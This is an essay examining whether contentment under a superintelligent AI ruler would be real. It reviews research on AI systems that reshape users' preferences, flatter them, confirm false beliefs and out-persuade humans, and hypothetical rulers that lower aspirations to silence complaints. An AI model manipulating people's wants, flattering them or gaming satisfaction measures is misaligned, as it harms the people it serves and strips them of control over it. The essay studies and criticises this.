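In China the gaps look larger. Robinson and Tannenberg ran four online list experiments for *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019) and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick reported that more than 90% of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did by the list method. If both figures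 are accurate, between about a fifth and two fifths of those who said they supported the party did not support it.

Carter and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on support, because a frightened person may not trust a list either. But Frye and colleagues' results suggest that true support could be higher than these figures, since a list can produce a 20-point gap even when nobody is pretending. The largest Chinese gaps are harder to explain this way, but a placebo list in the same survey is still the best way to measure how much of any gap is real.

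*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), a more recent review of ways to measure repression, concludes that preference falsification may be more limited than researchers have usually assumed, and that direct questions sometimes work better than lists. The review draws partly on the Putin study, so it doesn't independently confirm that study's findings. It also cites *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021), in which Shen and Truex compared how often people in different countries left sensitive survey questions unanswered. That method can miss people who answer but lie. Together these studies suggest that hidden opposition varies widely between countries and is easy to overestimate, even under a repressive government.

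All of these studies measure support for a leader or a party, which is only loosely related to having a grievance. A man who sincerely admires Putin may also be furious about his local hospital and afraid to criticise its director. A list experiment about the hospital would show only the share of people who were unhappy with it. It couldn't identify the man or reveal what had happened to him, so it couldn't replace his complaint.

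### Complaints that never arrive

Even when people complain, their complaints may not reach the ruler. In the Chinese prefecture of Xinyang, officials reported a huge harvest in 1959, during the Great Leap Forward, and then took grain from villages that had little to spare. The journalist Yang Jisheng, in *Tombstone*, his history of the famine, estimates that at least a million of the prefecture's eight million people died. Many of them had asked for help, but local leaders had the post office hold back more than 12,000 letters to the outside. The letter writers knew they were starving, wanted food and risked saying so, but an official in Beijing who judged the prefecture by its mail would have heard nothing from them.

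Mao Zedong had helped to cause this silence. In the summer of 1959, he dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap, and a campaign against other doubters followed. A local leader who forwarded the letters would have admitted that his harvest figures were false at a time when pessimism could end his career, so officials in Beijing did not need to order the post office to stop the mail.

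Officials can also lose complaints through carelessness. If complaints pass through five offices and each forwards four out of five, only about a third reach the top. The ruler can still compare districts if the losses are random, but not if officials mostly drop the complaints that make them look bad. Suppose people in a well-run district send 100 complaints and the local office forwards 90. People in a badly run district send 800, but officials there fear blame and forward only 80. If the ruler sends her only inspector to the district with the most forwarded complaints, he will go to the well-run one.

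## What quiet would show under a superintelligent ruler

People could tell a superintelligent ruler directly what was wrong, and it could keep a record of every word, so it wouldn't depend on local officials like those who stopped the mail in Xinyang. This would make people's silence better evidence that they were content. But the ruler could also have far more influence than any human government over what people know and want, which would make their silence weaker evidence.

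### Why quiet might be more informative

A defender of a superintelligent ruler can argue that it would repair all four links between a bad condition and a recorded complaint. It could measure everyone's blood pressure and check every bedroom for mould, so few people would be ill or badly housed without knowing it. If it made good homes and medicine abundant, fewer people would have to give up on them. Complaining could be safe, because the ruler wouldn't need to keep tenants quiet to avoid paying for repairs. It could log each complaint itself, and it could ask everyone how their lives were going instead of waiting for them to speak.

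If each link held 99 times in 100, about 96% of badly off people would complain and 4% would stay silent. If 95% of content people also stayed silent, as in the earlier example, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95 ÷ 0.039, or about 24. An observer who initially gave a person a 70% chance of being content could raise that to 98% on finding her silent, compared with 88% in the outspoken population.

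Abundance would probably have limits, though. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) considers an economy in which AI can do much of the valuable cognitive work, and lists what might still be scarce, including land, energy, human attention, care, and positional goods, which only some people can have, such as the best view in town. A ruler could build a million dry flats but couldn't give everyone the one that overlooks the sea, so people would still have a reason to talk themselves out of wanting it.

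People also probably wouldn't feel safe complaining. A tenant who fears eviction can ask her neighbours what happened to others who complained. But a ruler that controlled housing, work and medicine could punish complainers in ways too small to trace, such as a slightly later hospital appointment, and even an honest ruler would have trouble proving that it didn't. James Scott found that subordinates speak most freely where their superiors can't hear them. Under this ruler there might be no such place, which could make people who feared it quieter.

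### Why it might be less informative

The likelihood ratio of 24 holds only if the ruler leaves people's wants alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has adjusted everyone's wants to fit what they have, which would make people who are badly off, judged by what they lack, as quiet as anyone else. The probability that a badly off person is silent then rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.039, or about 13%, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 7. If the chance is 50%, the ratio falls to about 1.9, so even a moderate suspicion of adjustment removes most of the silence's value as evidence.

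When everyone has the same ruler, finding more silent people adds little evidence that they are content, because one cause could explain all the silence. If the tenants of a thousand different landlords are all silent, an observer can reasonably doubt that every landlord has frightened or manipulated his tenants. Asking the ruler's whole population would give an exact count of the people who say they are content, but it wouldn't show why they say so.

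Asking could also change the answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research suggesting that people often form their preferences when asked about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the two figures carry the same information. A ruler that asked everyone about their lives every day could influence how they saw their lives each time, even if it only wanted to find out.

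People may also be unable to imagine anything better. In the Indian villages that reserved council leadership for women, girls' ambitions rose after they saw women in charge. Under a single worldwide ruler, people might have no differently governed society to observe. They could learn about earlier societies, but mostly from books and films that the ruler had chosen or made. Even an accurate history might not help them imagine a kind of freedom or work that nobody had yet tried.

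The problem would get worse with time. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that conditions early in life shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. Germans who became poor minded it for years, but most of them could remember being better off. Someone born under the ruler would have no earlier life to compare with her present one. For the same reason, no one could use Elster's test, which is to return her to her old situation and see whether her old wants come back.

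The ruler's defender can reply that someone born in a democracy also has no earlier life to compare with her present one, and that her surroundings shaped what she wants too. But her parents, teachers and newspapers usually disagree with one another, and she can visit countries that do things differently. If one ruler controlled all these influences, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right.

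### A cheap way to close a gap

An invented example shows how a well-meaning ruler could end up lowering people's aspirations. On some scale of how well people live, each person aspires to 10 and has 6. Raising what a person has by one unit takes 5 units of resources, while lowering what they aspire to by one unit takes 1. The ruler wants to eliminate the gap using the fewest resources, so it lowers everyone's aspirations to 6.

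| | She aspires to | She has | Gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ruler acts | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| It raises what she has | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| It lowers what she aspires to | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The ruler spends 4 instead of 20. If people complain only when they have less than they aspire to, complaints stop under either policy, so an observer who looks only at complaints can't tell which one the ruler chose.

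A ruler could choose to lower people's aspirations without disliking anyone or wanting power. Suppose it has 400 units to spend on 100 people. It can satisfy 20 of them by giving them more, leaving 80 dissatisfied, or it can satisfy all 100 by lowering their aspirations. A ruler that cares only about dissatisfaction, and equally about everyone's, will lower aspirations, and may even regard the other option as favouritism.

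A superintelligent ruler could lower people's aspirations without planning to. It might try two history courses in different districts, find that people who took one of them complain less ten years later, and adopt that course everywhere. The course may reduce complaints because it leaves out how well people in other times and places have lived, but the ruler could choose it on the complaint figures alone.

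The outcome depends on the prices. If abundance meant that raising what people have cost only 0.5 per unit, the same ruler would spend 2 and give everyone 10. This is the strongest reply to the example, because a superintelligent system might be extremely good at producing things. But it might also be extremely good at persuasion, so either method could be cheaper. More production would not help with positional goods such as the sea view, which one person can have only if another goes without. A ruler that only minimised the gap would therefore have reason to supply whatever was plentiful and teach people not to want the rest.

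Lowering aspirations might also become harder as they fell. If lowering them by successive units took effort of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the easiest policy would be to lower aspirations by three units and raise what people have by one, for a total effort of 12. People would then have 7 and want 7. They would be slightly better off, and the ruler could truthfully say so.

Finally, people tend to want more as they get more, so such a ruler has less reason to increase what they have. Suppose each unit a person gains raises her aspirations by half a unit. The gap would then close only when she had 14, at a cost of 40. She would be much better off at 14 than at 6, but the ruler's objective doesn't count how much she has.

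### Which of a person's wants should count

One way to prevent this would be to judge the ruler by the 10 that people wanted before it acted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this idea and seven alternatives, and finds a problem with each.

They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of how an AI system makes decisions. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. The system receives a reward R(s, a, s′) and tries to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays the same throughout, which assumes that the person whose preferences it represents never changes her mind.

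Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. The reward becomes R(s, a, s′; θ), so she can evaluate the same event differently after she changes. The system's actions can affect both θ and s. In the example above, s is the 6 that a person has and θ is the 10 she aspires to. The ruler can change either number.

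The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have. Its main example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. Bob's reward is −100 the first time and +100 each later time. If the system counts his reward at each moment and looks at least three steps ahead, it will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he will approve afterwards.

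The paper also proves a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible cognitive states and the system can irreversibly move her from one to the other. If her average reward after the change can be higher than the best she could get without it, a system that counts her reward at each moment will make the change, provided it looks far enough ahead. This is worrying in a ruler that plans for centuries, because the higher reward has plenty of time to make up for any reward lost in changing people.

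The eight objectives differ in whose evaluations the system tries to satisfy.

| Objective | Evaluations that count | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any objections she had before the system changed her |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
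| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her to improve her wants further, and can still permit harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, if her wants develop as they would have without the system | Rules out good influence, and may leave little the system can do |
| Myopic reward | Her immediate reaction | Permits quick influence, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
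| Privileged reward | Those of one "correct" cognitive state | Someone must decide which is correct, and pursuing it can still change her for the worse |
| ParetoUD | Those of every cognitive state she could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Judging the ruler by people's initial wants would stop it from getting credit for lowering their aspirations from 10 to 6. But if Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have a reason to keep him one, and to change him back if he ever had doubts. It can also change people unintentionally. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it while he was miserable.

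It isn't clear what the initial wants of people born under the ruler would be. A newborn wants milk and warmth, and by the time she has political views, the ruler has been influencing her for years. It is hardly easier to use the wants she would have had without the ruler, because her parents might never have met. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what inaction means in practice. It would be especially hard for a ruler, since hospitals and water supplies might fail if it did nothing.

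ParetoUD avoids choosing between a person's possible selves. It permits a policy only if every self would consider it at least as good as inaction, and if no other policy that passes this test would be better for some selves and worse for none. Leaving the ruler's costs aside, this works well for the gap example, because someone who aspires to 10 would be glad to have 10, and someone who aspires to 6 presumably wouldn't mind having more. It works less well when the selves want different things. The girl who left school at twelve wanted an education, but the contented weaver she became would miss her loom, so one of them might veto whatever the ruler proposed. Enoch's hungry woman might veto a second helping. A ruler that had to satisfy every possible self could probably cure painful diseases, but might not be able to reform a school or a marriage.

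These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows people's reward functions and how they change, which makes its job easier than it would be in practice. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and children whose wants are changing without having a theory of which wants should count. That is encouraging for an AI assistant but less so for a ruler, since a friend who gets it wrong affects one person, who can stop taking his advice.

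### Governing how people's wants form

Two papers from 2026 treat people's wants as partly a product of the systems that serve them. Ruan argues that an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create or narrow, and that satisfying them wouldn't show that people were living well. Ruan would also ask whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can change their aims and can help govern the systems that affect their choices. Kanwal and Tran want developers to regulate how AI systems change people's preferences over time. They say, among other things, that people should endorse the changes on reflection and that the changes should rest on accurate beliefs rather than manipulation.

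These are better standards than satisfaction alone, and a ruler that lowered people's aspirations by hiding how others lived would fail several of them. But both papers are mainly conceptual, and the hungry woman also endorses her wants on reflection, so someone must decide whether her endorsement is good enough. If the ruler decides, it will be judging whether its own influence on people was proper, and that judgement will be no more independent than their contentment.

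The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a more favourable view of AI systems that steer people. In *Brave new world?* (2025), he defends "choice engines", AI tools that would help consumers choose products and that the law might permit or require. They could correct for missing information and for biases that lead people to harm their future selves. For example, a choice engine might tell a car buyer how much the fuel for a cheap but inefficient car would cost her over ten years. Sunstein wants to preserve a high degree of freedom of choice because people care about different things. He also warns that choice engines could be biased themselves, manipulate consumers or be exploited by self-interested people, so he wants legal safeguards.

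This gives the ruler's defender a good argument. If people choose badly when they are tired or poorly informed, their present wants are open to question, and a system that helps them want something better may benefit them. However, Sunstein is defending a shopping adviser that is subject to law. A buyer can ignore its advice and choose a car that uses more fuel, and if the adviser cheats her, a court can penalise the company that runs it. If the adviser were also the ruler, it would be responsible for the safeguards against itself.

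Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, criticises Sunstein's earlier work on nudges, which change what people choose without removing any options. Enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out is one example. Sunstein has argued that nudges are unavoidable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus replies that many influences on choice resemble an old city's street plan, which nobody designed. He also argues that only a totalitarian government can treat everything it leaves alone as its own choice. He worries that AI could nudge people so pervasively that paternalism would become "soft totalitarianism", and that people would stop testing different ideas and learning from one another's mistakes.

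If Koralus is right, a quiet population would be a bad sign even if nobody in it were unhappy, because disagreement is one way people find out what is wrong. He would prefer AI systems that ask people good questions and help them think, as Socrates did. A ruler could do this too, and the silence of people who regularly argued with it would be stronger evidence of contentment, though the ruler would still choose which questions to ask.

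### What people approve of in present AI systems

No AI system governs people, but researchers have studied whether users approve of AI behaviour that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They used another instance of Claude to look for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect her own values. Some users believed they were being watched or persecuted, and the assistant told them this was "CONFIRMED". For others it wrote romantic messages, which they sent word for word.

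The most common kind of severe case, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. All three kinds of potentially disempowering conversation received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or made moral judgements that weren't their own. That is unsurprising, because the researchers often identified those cases by signs of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

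An official who relied on thumbs down to find harmful conversations would therefore have missed many of them, especially those in which users had come to believe something false. The ratings don't show that users liked these conversations for being disempowering. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Claude also has much less power than a ruler. It can't evict anyone or decide what schools teach, and a user who dislikes its advice can ask a friend instead.

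Experiments on flattery give better evidence of cause and effect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one case described by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

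Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such replies. In one, which Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes in detail, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

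Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the chatbots, flattery probably caused both the change in judgement and the higher ratings. The change was not clearly harmful in every case, since some people may have been in the right. These were also single conversations about fairly minor disputes, and the other party could still tell the user that she was wrong. Under a superintelligent ruler, the other party might be getting advice from the same source.

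A ruler that wanted to lower people's aspirations would also have to be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. When the researchers limited the AI to human-length messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage seems to come from making many more factual claims, and participants could hardly tell which were false.

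In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with an unrelated chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by less than 7 pence. So AI can influence what people do with small amounts of money as well as what they say.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is some evidence against the assumption that lowering aspirations would take little effort, since one conversation apparently has little lasting effect. However, the participants had volunteered for a study and talked to the AI for a median of 14 minutes, or less in the donation experiment. A ruler could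 talk to people from childhood and arrange for them to hear the same view elsewhere. The experiments also concerned opinions on particular policies and a small donation, and someone may be easier to persuade about a tax than about whether she is hungry.

### Whether contentment would make people free

Suppose the ruler passes every test. Its people have plenty, know about other ways to live, speak without fear and are really content. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to think something could still be wrong.

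In a 2011 article on freedom, Pettit starts from Isaiah Berlin's point that a prisoner can't become free by losing his wish to leave. Berlin compared freedom to having open doors, including doors that a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit asks us to imagine that each door has a keeper who can open or close it as he likes. A person might flatter the keepers until they agreed to leave every door open. Pettit argues that if adapting her wants to the closed doors wouldn't make her free, winning over the keepers wouldn't either. In both cases she has adjusted to the keepers' power over her without ending it.

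A tenant whose landlord can evict her at will might bring him cake every Sunday, and he might grow so fond of her that he never thinks of evicting her. Her home is then fairly secure, but only while he stays fond of her. On Pettit's view, she is free in this respect only once he can no longer evict her at will, for example because the law protects her. Pettit calls this freedom as non-domination, and people living under a state have it only if the people control how the state uses its power.

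A population that had come to love its superintelligent ruler would resemble the prisoner who no longer wants to leave, while one that had successfully designed its ruler to be kind would be more like the tenant with the cake. Both populations might really be content, but neither would be free in Pettit's sense if the ruler could ignore them whenever it chose.

Berlin's defenders can point out that the prisoner's door is locked, while a person with a friendly keeper can walk through open doors. If the keeper will certainly never close them, the person may seem to have lost nothing. This objection is stronger for an AI ruler than for a landlord, because designers might be able to make its kindness much more reliable than human affection. Pettit would reply that the person still goes through the doors only with the keeper's permission. That may not trouble someone who values freedom only because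 it helps people live well.

But anyone who agrees with Berlin about the prisoner, and thinks that being subject to another's will is bad in itself, can't justify the ruler by pointing to its subjects' contentment. If the subjects could dismiss the ruler, their contentment would be a good reason for them to keep it. If they couldn't, their contentment would show at most that the ruler was treating them well.

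## How a ruler could test whether contentment is real

Suppose a superintelligent ruler took over a town's schools thirty years ago. Every spring since then, someone has left a petition in the library asking for the town to run its schools again. Hundreds of people signed it at first, then fewer did, and nobody has signed it for the past five years. The ruler wants to find out whether people have come to like its schools or are silent for some other reason.

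### What watching can't settle

The ruler could begin by watching what people do. Ana, for example, passes the same petition every week and never signs it, and at least four explanations fit her behavior.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler to run the schools | She does what will get her what she wants | Doesn't sign |
| The town to run them | She does the opposite of what would get her what she wants | Doesn't sign |
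| The town to run them | She does what will get her what she wants, unless it might cause trouble | Doesn't sign |
| Neither in particular | She does whatever she did last year | Doesn't sign |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behaviour leaves this kind of ambiguity. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which is her way of choosing. Applying p to R gives her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation. An observer sees only π and has to work back to p and R. Any guess about R is consistent with π, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. Watching Ana for longer doesn't help, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows all of π.

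Choosing the simplest explanation of people's behavior would not reliably show the ruler whether they are content. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Take a program for a mother who wants the ruler's schools and chooses sensibly. Adding two minus signs turns it into a program for a mother who wants the opposite and chooses against her own wishes, so the two explanations are about equally simple. One of the simplest explanations is that a person wants to do whatever she does, and a ruler that accepted it would conclude that everybody was always content. A realistic account of Ana, with her fears and bad habits, is probably more complicated, though the argument for this is informal.

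More intelligence wouldn't solve the ruler's problem, which would remain even with unlimited data. The ruler needs assumptions about how people choose that don't come from watching them, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, such as that their neighbours don't regularly do the opposite of what they want. This assumption rules out the perverse version of Ana.

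To tell fear from contentment, the ruler also has to intervene. It could make signing safe and see whether Ana then signs. It would still have to assume that people who know they are safe mostly sign for what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example about poker. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. An observer could learn more by watching her play when she knows what Bob holds. The observer could also examine how her brain reached the decision, but only by assuming something about what her brain activity represented.

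Inference from behaviour can work well when the assumptions are good. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists use. In both fields, many reward functions fit the same choices. Even so, one project used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers care about in a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. We can fairly safely assume that drivers want to arrive, and they choose between real routes every day. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far people can depart from the standard assumptions before such inferences go wrong.

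The town is a harder case because for thirty years nobody there has been able to choose between the ruler's schools and the town's own. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people actually encounter.

### Offering the schools back

The ruler can let the town vote on whether to run its own schools with the same budget. The vote would reveal people who had thought asking was pointless. It should also reveal some whose wants had adapted, since Elster expects their original wants to return once the constraint goes away.

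Votes like this sometimes surprise observers. In Camden, New Jersey, where the mayor used to appoint the school board, voters decided by 62% to 38% in 2018 to elect it themselves. PhillyVoice's *Camden voters will now choose their own school board members* (2018) described the result as surprising. In Newark, where the state took over the schools in 1995, students and parents protested regularly, according to WNYC's *Newark Regains Local Control of Schools, 21 Years Later* (2017). Newark's voters chose to keep an elected board in 2018, but Chalkbeat's *Election results* (2018) reports that people widely expected this.

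One vote may not settle the matter for long. Boston's mayor has appointed its school committee since 1992. In 1996, 69% of voters opposed going back to an elected one, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Let's place our schools directly under the mayor*. In 2021, nearly 80% supported going back, GBH (2021) reports. The 2021 vote wasn't binding, and WBUR (2023) explains that a change also needed the approval of the city council and the mayor. The ruler should therefore repeat the vote every few years, and should make it binding, because people may vote more freely for something they don't expect to get.

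The ruler could also misread the result if people didn't see the offer as real. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, mistakes about which options a person considered were often harmless, but the worst ones led the robot to believe the opposite of what it should. If people in the town expect the ruler to take the schools back after the first bad exam results, they aren't choosing between two kinds of school, and their votes will make the ruler's schools look more popular than they are.

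A very capable ruler could spoil this test by having run the schools for so long. After thirty years, perhaps nobody in the town knows how to hire a teacher or draw up a timetable. People might then vote to leave the schools with the ruler because they expected to do a bad job, even if they would have liked to run them. Elster's safeguard wouldn't prevent this, because it requires only that people know they are free to choose otherwise. The ruler could train people before the vote and let the town change its mind later. The vote would still miss parents who didn't know what was wrong with the present schools or who thought the offer was a trap.

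### What the option is worth to people who decline it

People who vote to leave the schools with the ruler may still value being able to take them back. In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, the philosopher Annalisa Costella suggests a way to find out whether they do. In her example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans medical education. He then comes to prefer farming. This raises Berlin's problem, because Bob can still do what he now likes best.

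Costella counts an option as adding to his freedom if it meets three conditions.

1. He can compare it with the option he likes best.
2. He isn't indifferent between the two, as he would be if he were happy to toss a coin.
3. At least one thing he cares about favours it over the option he likes best.

Being beaten to death fails the third condition, because nothing Bob cares about favours it. Medicine passes if he still cares about curing people, even though he now cares more about working outdoors. Costella argues that adaptive preferences generally pass because, on the leading accounts, adaptation may change how much each concern matters to a person but doesn't change which option it favours.

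Suppose Ana votes for the ruler's schools. The ruler can ask whether she would have been happy to let a coin toss decide, and whether anything would be better if the town ran the schools. If she says she would know the teachers and her children would learn more about the town, then she loses something when that option is taken away, even though she wouldn't choose it. The ruler can't use her vote to show that removing the option does no harm.

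The test is easy to pass because most options have something to be said for them, so passing doesn't show how large the loss is. Costella also accepts that her proposal doesn't deal with what she calls higher-order adaptation, in which society has shaped a person's concerns. If the ruler's schools taught Ana as a child that only exam results matter, she may see nothing in favour of schools run by the town. The ruler could have taught her this without ever thinking about who should run the schools.

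### Telling people how they came to want what they want

Colburn's idea of covert influence suggests another test. Suppose the ruler edits the local news and has published ten stories about the old school board's failures for every story about its successes, because bad news attracts more readers. The ruler now tells people this. If Ana preferred the ruler's schools only because the old board seemed hopeless, she may reconsider.

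Any embarrassing admission might make people trust the ruler less, so the ruler needs a comparison group. It could tell a random half of the town about the school stories and the other half about an equally embarrassing decision about a road. If support for its schools falls from 65% to 60% in the first half and stays at 65% in the second, about 5% of people preferred its schools only because of an influence they couldn't see.

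This test can detect hidden influences on what people want. It won't reveal what a mother wants if she is afraid to speak, because she will give the safe answer before and after the admission. It also won't change the mind of someone who already knows she gave up on the petition because it always failed and now sincerely prefers to think about other things.

A superintelligent ruler would also have trouble giving a neutral explanation. Ana's preference has thousands of causes, and by choosing which ones to mention, the ruler could probably get either result without saying anything false. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related mistake, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the product. The same purchases could come from people whose wants have not changed but whose choices the system has overridden. Deciding what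 to disclose would also require the ruler to judge its own influence.

### Asking people who have tried both

Someone who has lived under both arrangements can compare them. Joseph Feaster led the 1996 campaign to keep Boston's appointed school committee. Twenty-five years later, CommonWealth Beacon reports, he said it wasn't working, though he was less sure what the answer was. His opinion carries some weight because he had once defended the committee. But fewer people can make this comparison as time passes. Bill Walczak, who founded a charter school in Boston, told WBUR that people had been very dissatisfied with the old elected committee. Many of those who voted to bring one back in 2021 were presumably too young to remember it.

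The ruler could give everyone recent experience of both town-run and ruler-run schools. For five years the town runs half the schools, chosen at random, while the ruler runs the rest, and then they swap. If 60% of parents in each half prefer the town's schools at the end, they have probably learned something about the schools, since the two groups had them in opposite orders. If most parents in each half instead prefer whichever kind they had last, they have probably just got used to it. This is a version of Elster's test for telling learning from habit, and it doesn't require anyone to move back to the countryside.

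The swap can reveal problems that people hadn't noticed and wants that had faded. It also gives people more information when they reflect on their preferences, as Bruckner asks them to. But frightened parents may still praise the ruler's schools, and parents whose judgement has adapted may apply that same judgement to both kinds of school.

Another problem is that a ruler trying to improve people's final judgement could do so by changing what they approve of. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob approved of the conspiracy theories once the system had made him a believer. Similarly, a ruler that cared about what parents would say after ten years could spend that time making them easier to please.

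### Measuring what people have

The ruler could instead ignore what people say for a while and look at their situation. It could test how well pupils read, find out whether parents know what children learn elsewhere, and check whether residents have any way to take the schools back. This is the best test for problems that people haven't noticed, as the blood pressure readings in Rajasthan showed. It also lets the ruler count how many people are badly off, which it can't do from complaints.

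Measurements won't show why people are quiet. If a third of sixteen-year-olds can't read a newspaper and nobody has complained, their parents may not know, may not mind or may be afraid to mention it. Nor will measurements settle what people ought to have. Suppose pupils read slightly better in the ruler's schools than in the town's. Someone who cares only about reading will think the townspeople have nothing to complain about, but someone who agrees with Pettit will say that they lack control over an important part of their lives, however well their children read. Khader would have the ruler discuss with the residents what to measure, which is sensible but brings back the problem of getting them to speak frankly.

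A very capable ruler could also get excellent results on whatever it measured while everything else suffered. If it judged schools by reading and arithmetic, pupils might excel at both but never learn to argue with a teacher. This could happen without the ruler intending it, as with the history course that reduced complaints.

### Hiding each answer

If people are afraid, the ruler can use a secret ballot or a list experiment to collect their opinions without revealing who said what. To find out whether people want the town to run its schools, the ruler could also have each person toss a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads says yes, and anyone who gets tails answers truthfully, so nobody can tell whether a person who says yes meant it.

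Suppose 650 of 1,000 people say yes. About 500 of them got heads and had to say yes. The other 150 are among the roughly 500 people who got tails, so about 30% want the town to run its schools. The coin flips make the estimate less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 36%. But if only 10% had said so when asked openly, many people were evidently hiding their views.

Where people have little to fear, a poll and a secret ballot should give similar results, as they did in Boston. In a poll of more than 500 likely voters in October 2021, 65% said they wanted an elected school committee and 14% opposed it, the Dorchester Reporter (2021) found. Among those who took a side, 82% were in favor, close to the nearly 80% who voted for it in secret the following month. The results give no sign that people were hiding their views from the pollster.

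Hiding people's answers doesn't reveal problems they haven't noticed or no longer mind, because they will honestly say no. It also works only if people trust that their answers are hidden. A ruler could watch the coin through a camera, or predict Ana's answer from what she reads. Even if it does neither, she may think it does and say no when her coin lands heads. If fewer than half of a large group said yes, that would suggest some people were doing this, because about half should get heads and say yes.

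The ruler also has to choose the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that the order of questions changed how people described their own values. A ruler that tried a hundred versions of the questions and kept the one with the most consistent answers might unintentionally keep one that made its schools look good.

### Comparing with people the ruler hasn't influenced

People who have never lived under the ruler can help show how it has changed its subjects' wants. Carroll and colleagues similarly define an AI system's influence as the difference between how people's wants develop with the system and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. Nobody can observe the same town both with and without the ruler, but similar towns may be a reasonable substitute. Boston, for example, was the only one of the 351 cities and towns in Massachusetts where voters didn't elect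 the school committee, according to The Tufts Daily's *Boston voters to decide whether to directly elect school committee* (2021), so there were many places to compare it with, though not all of them were similar.

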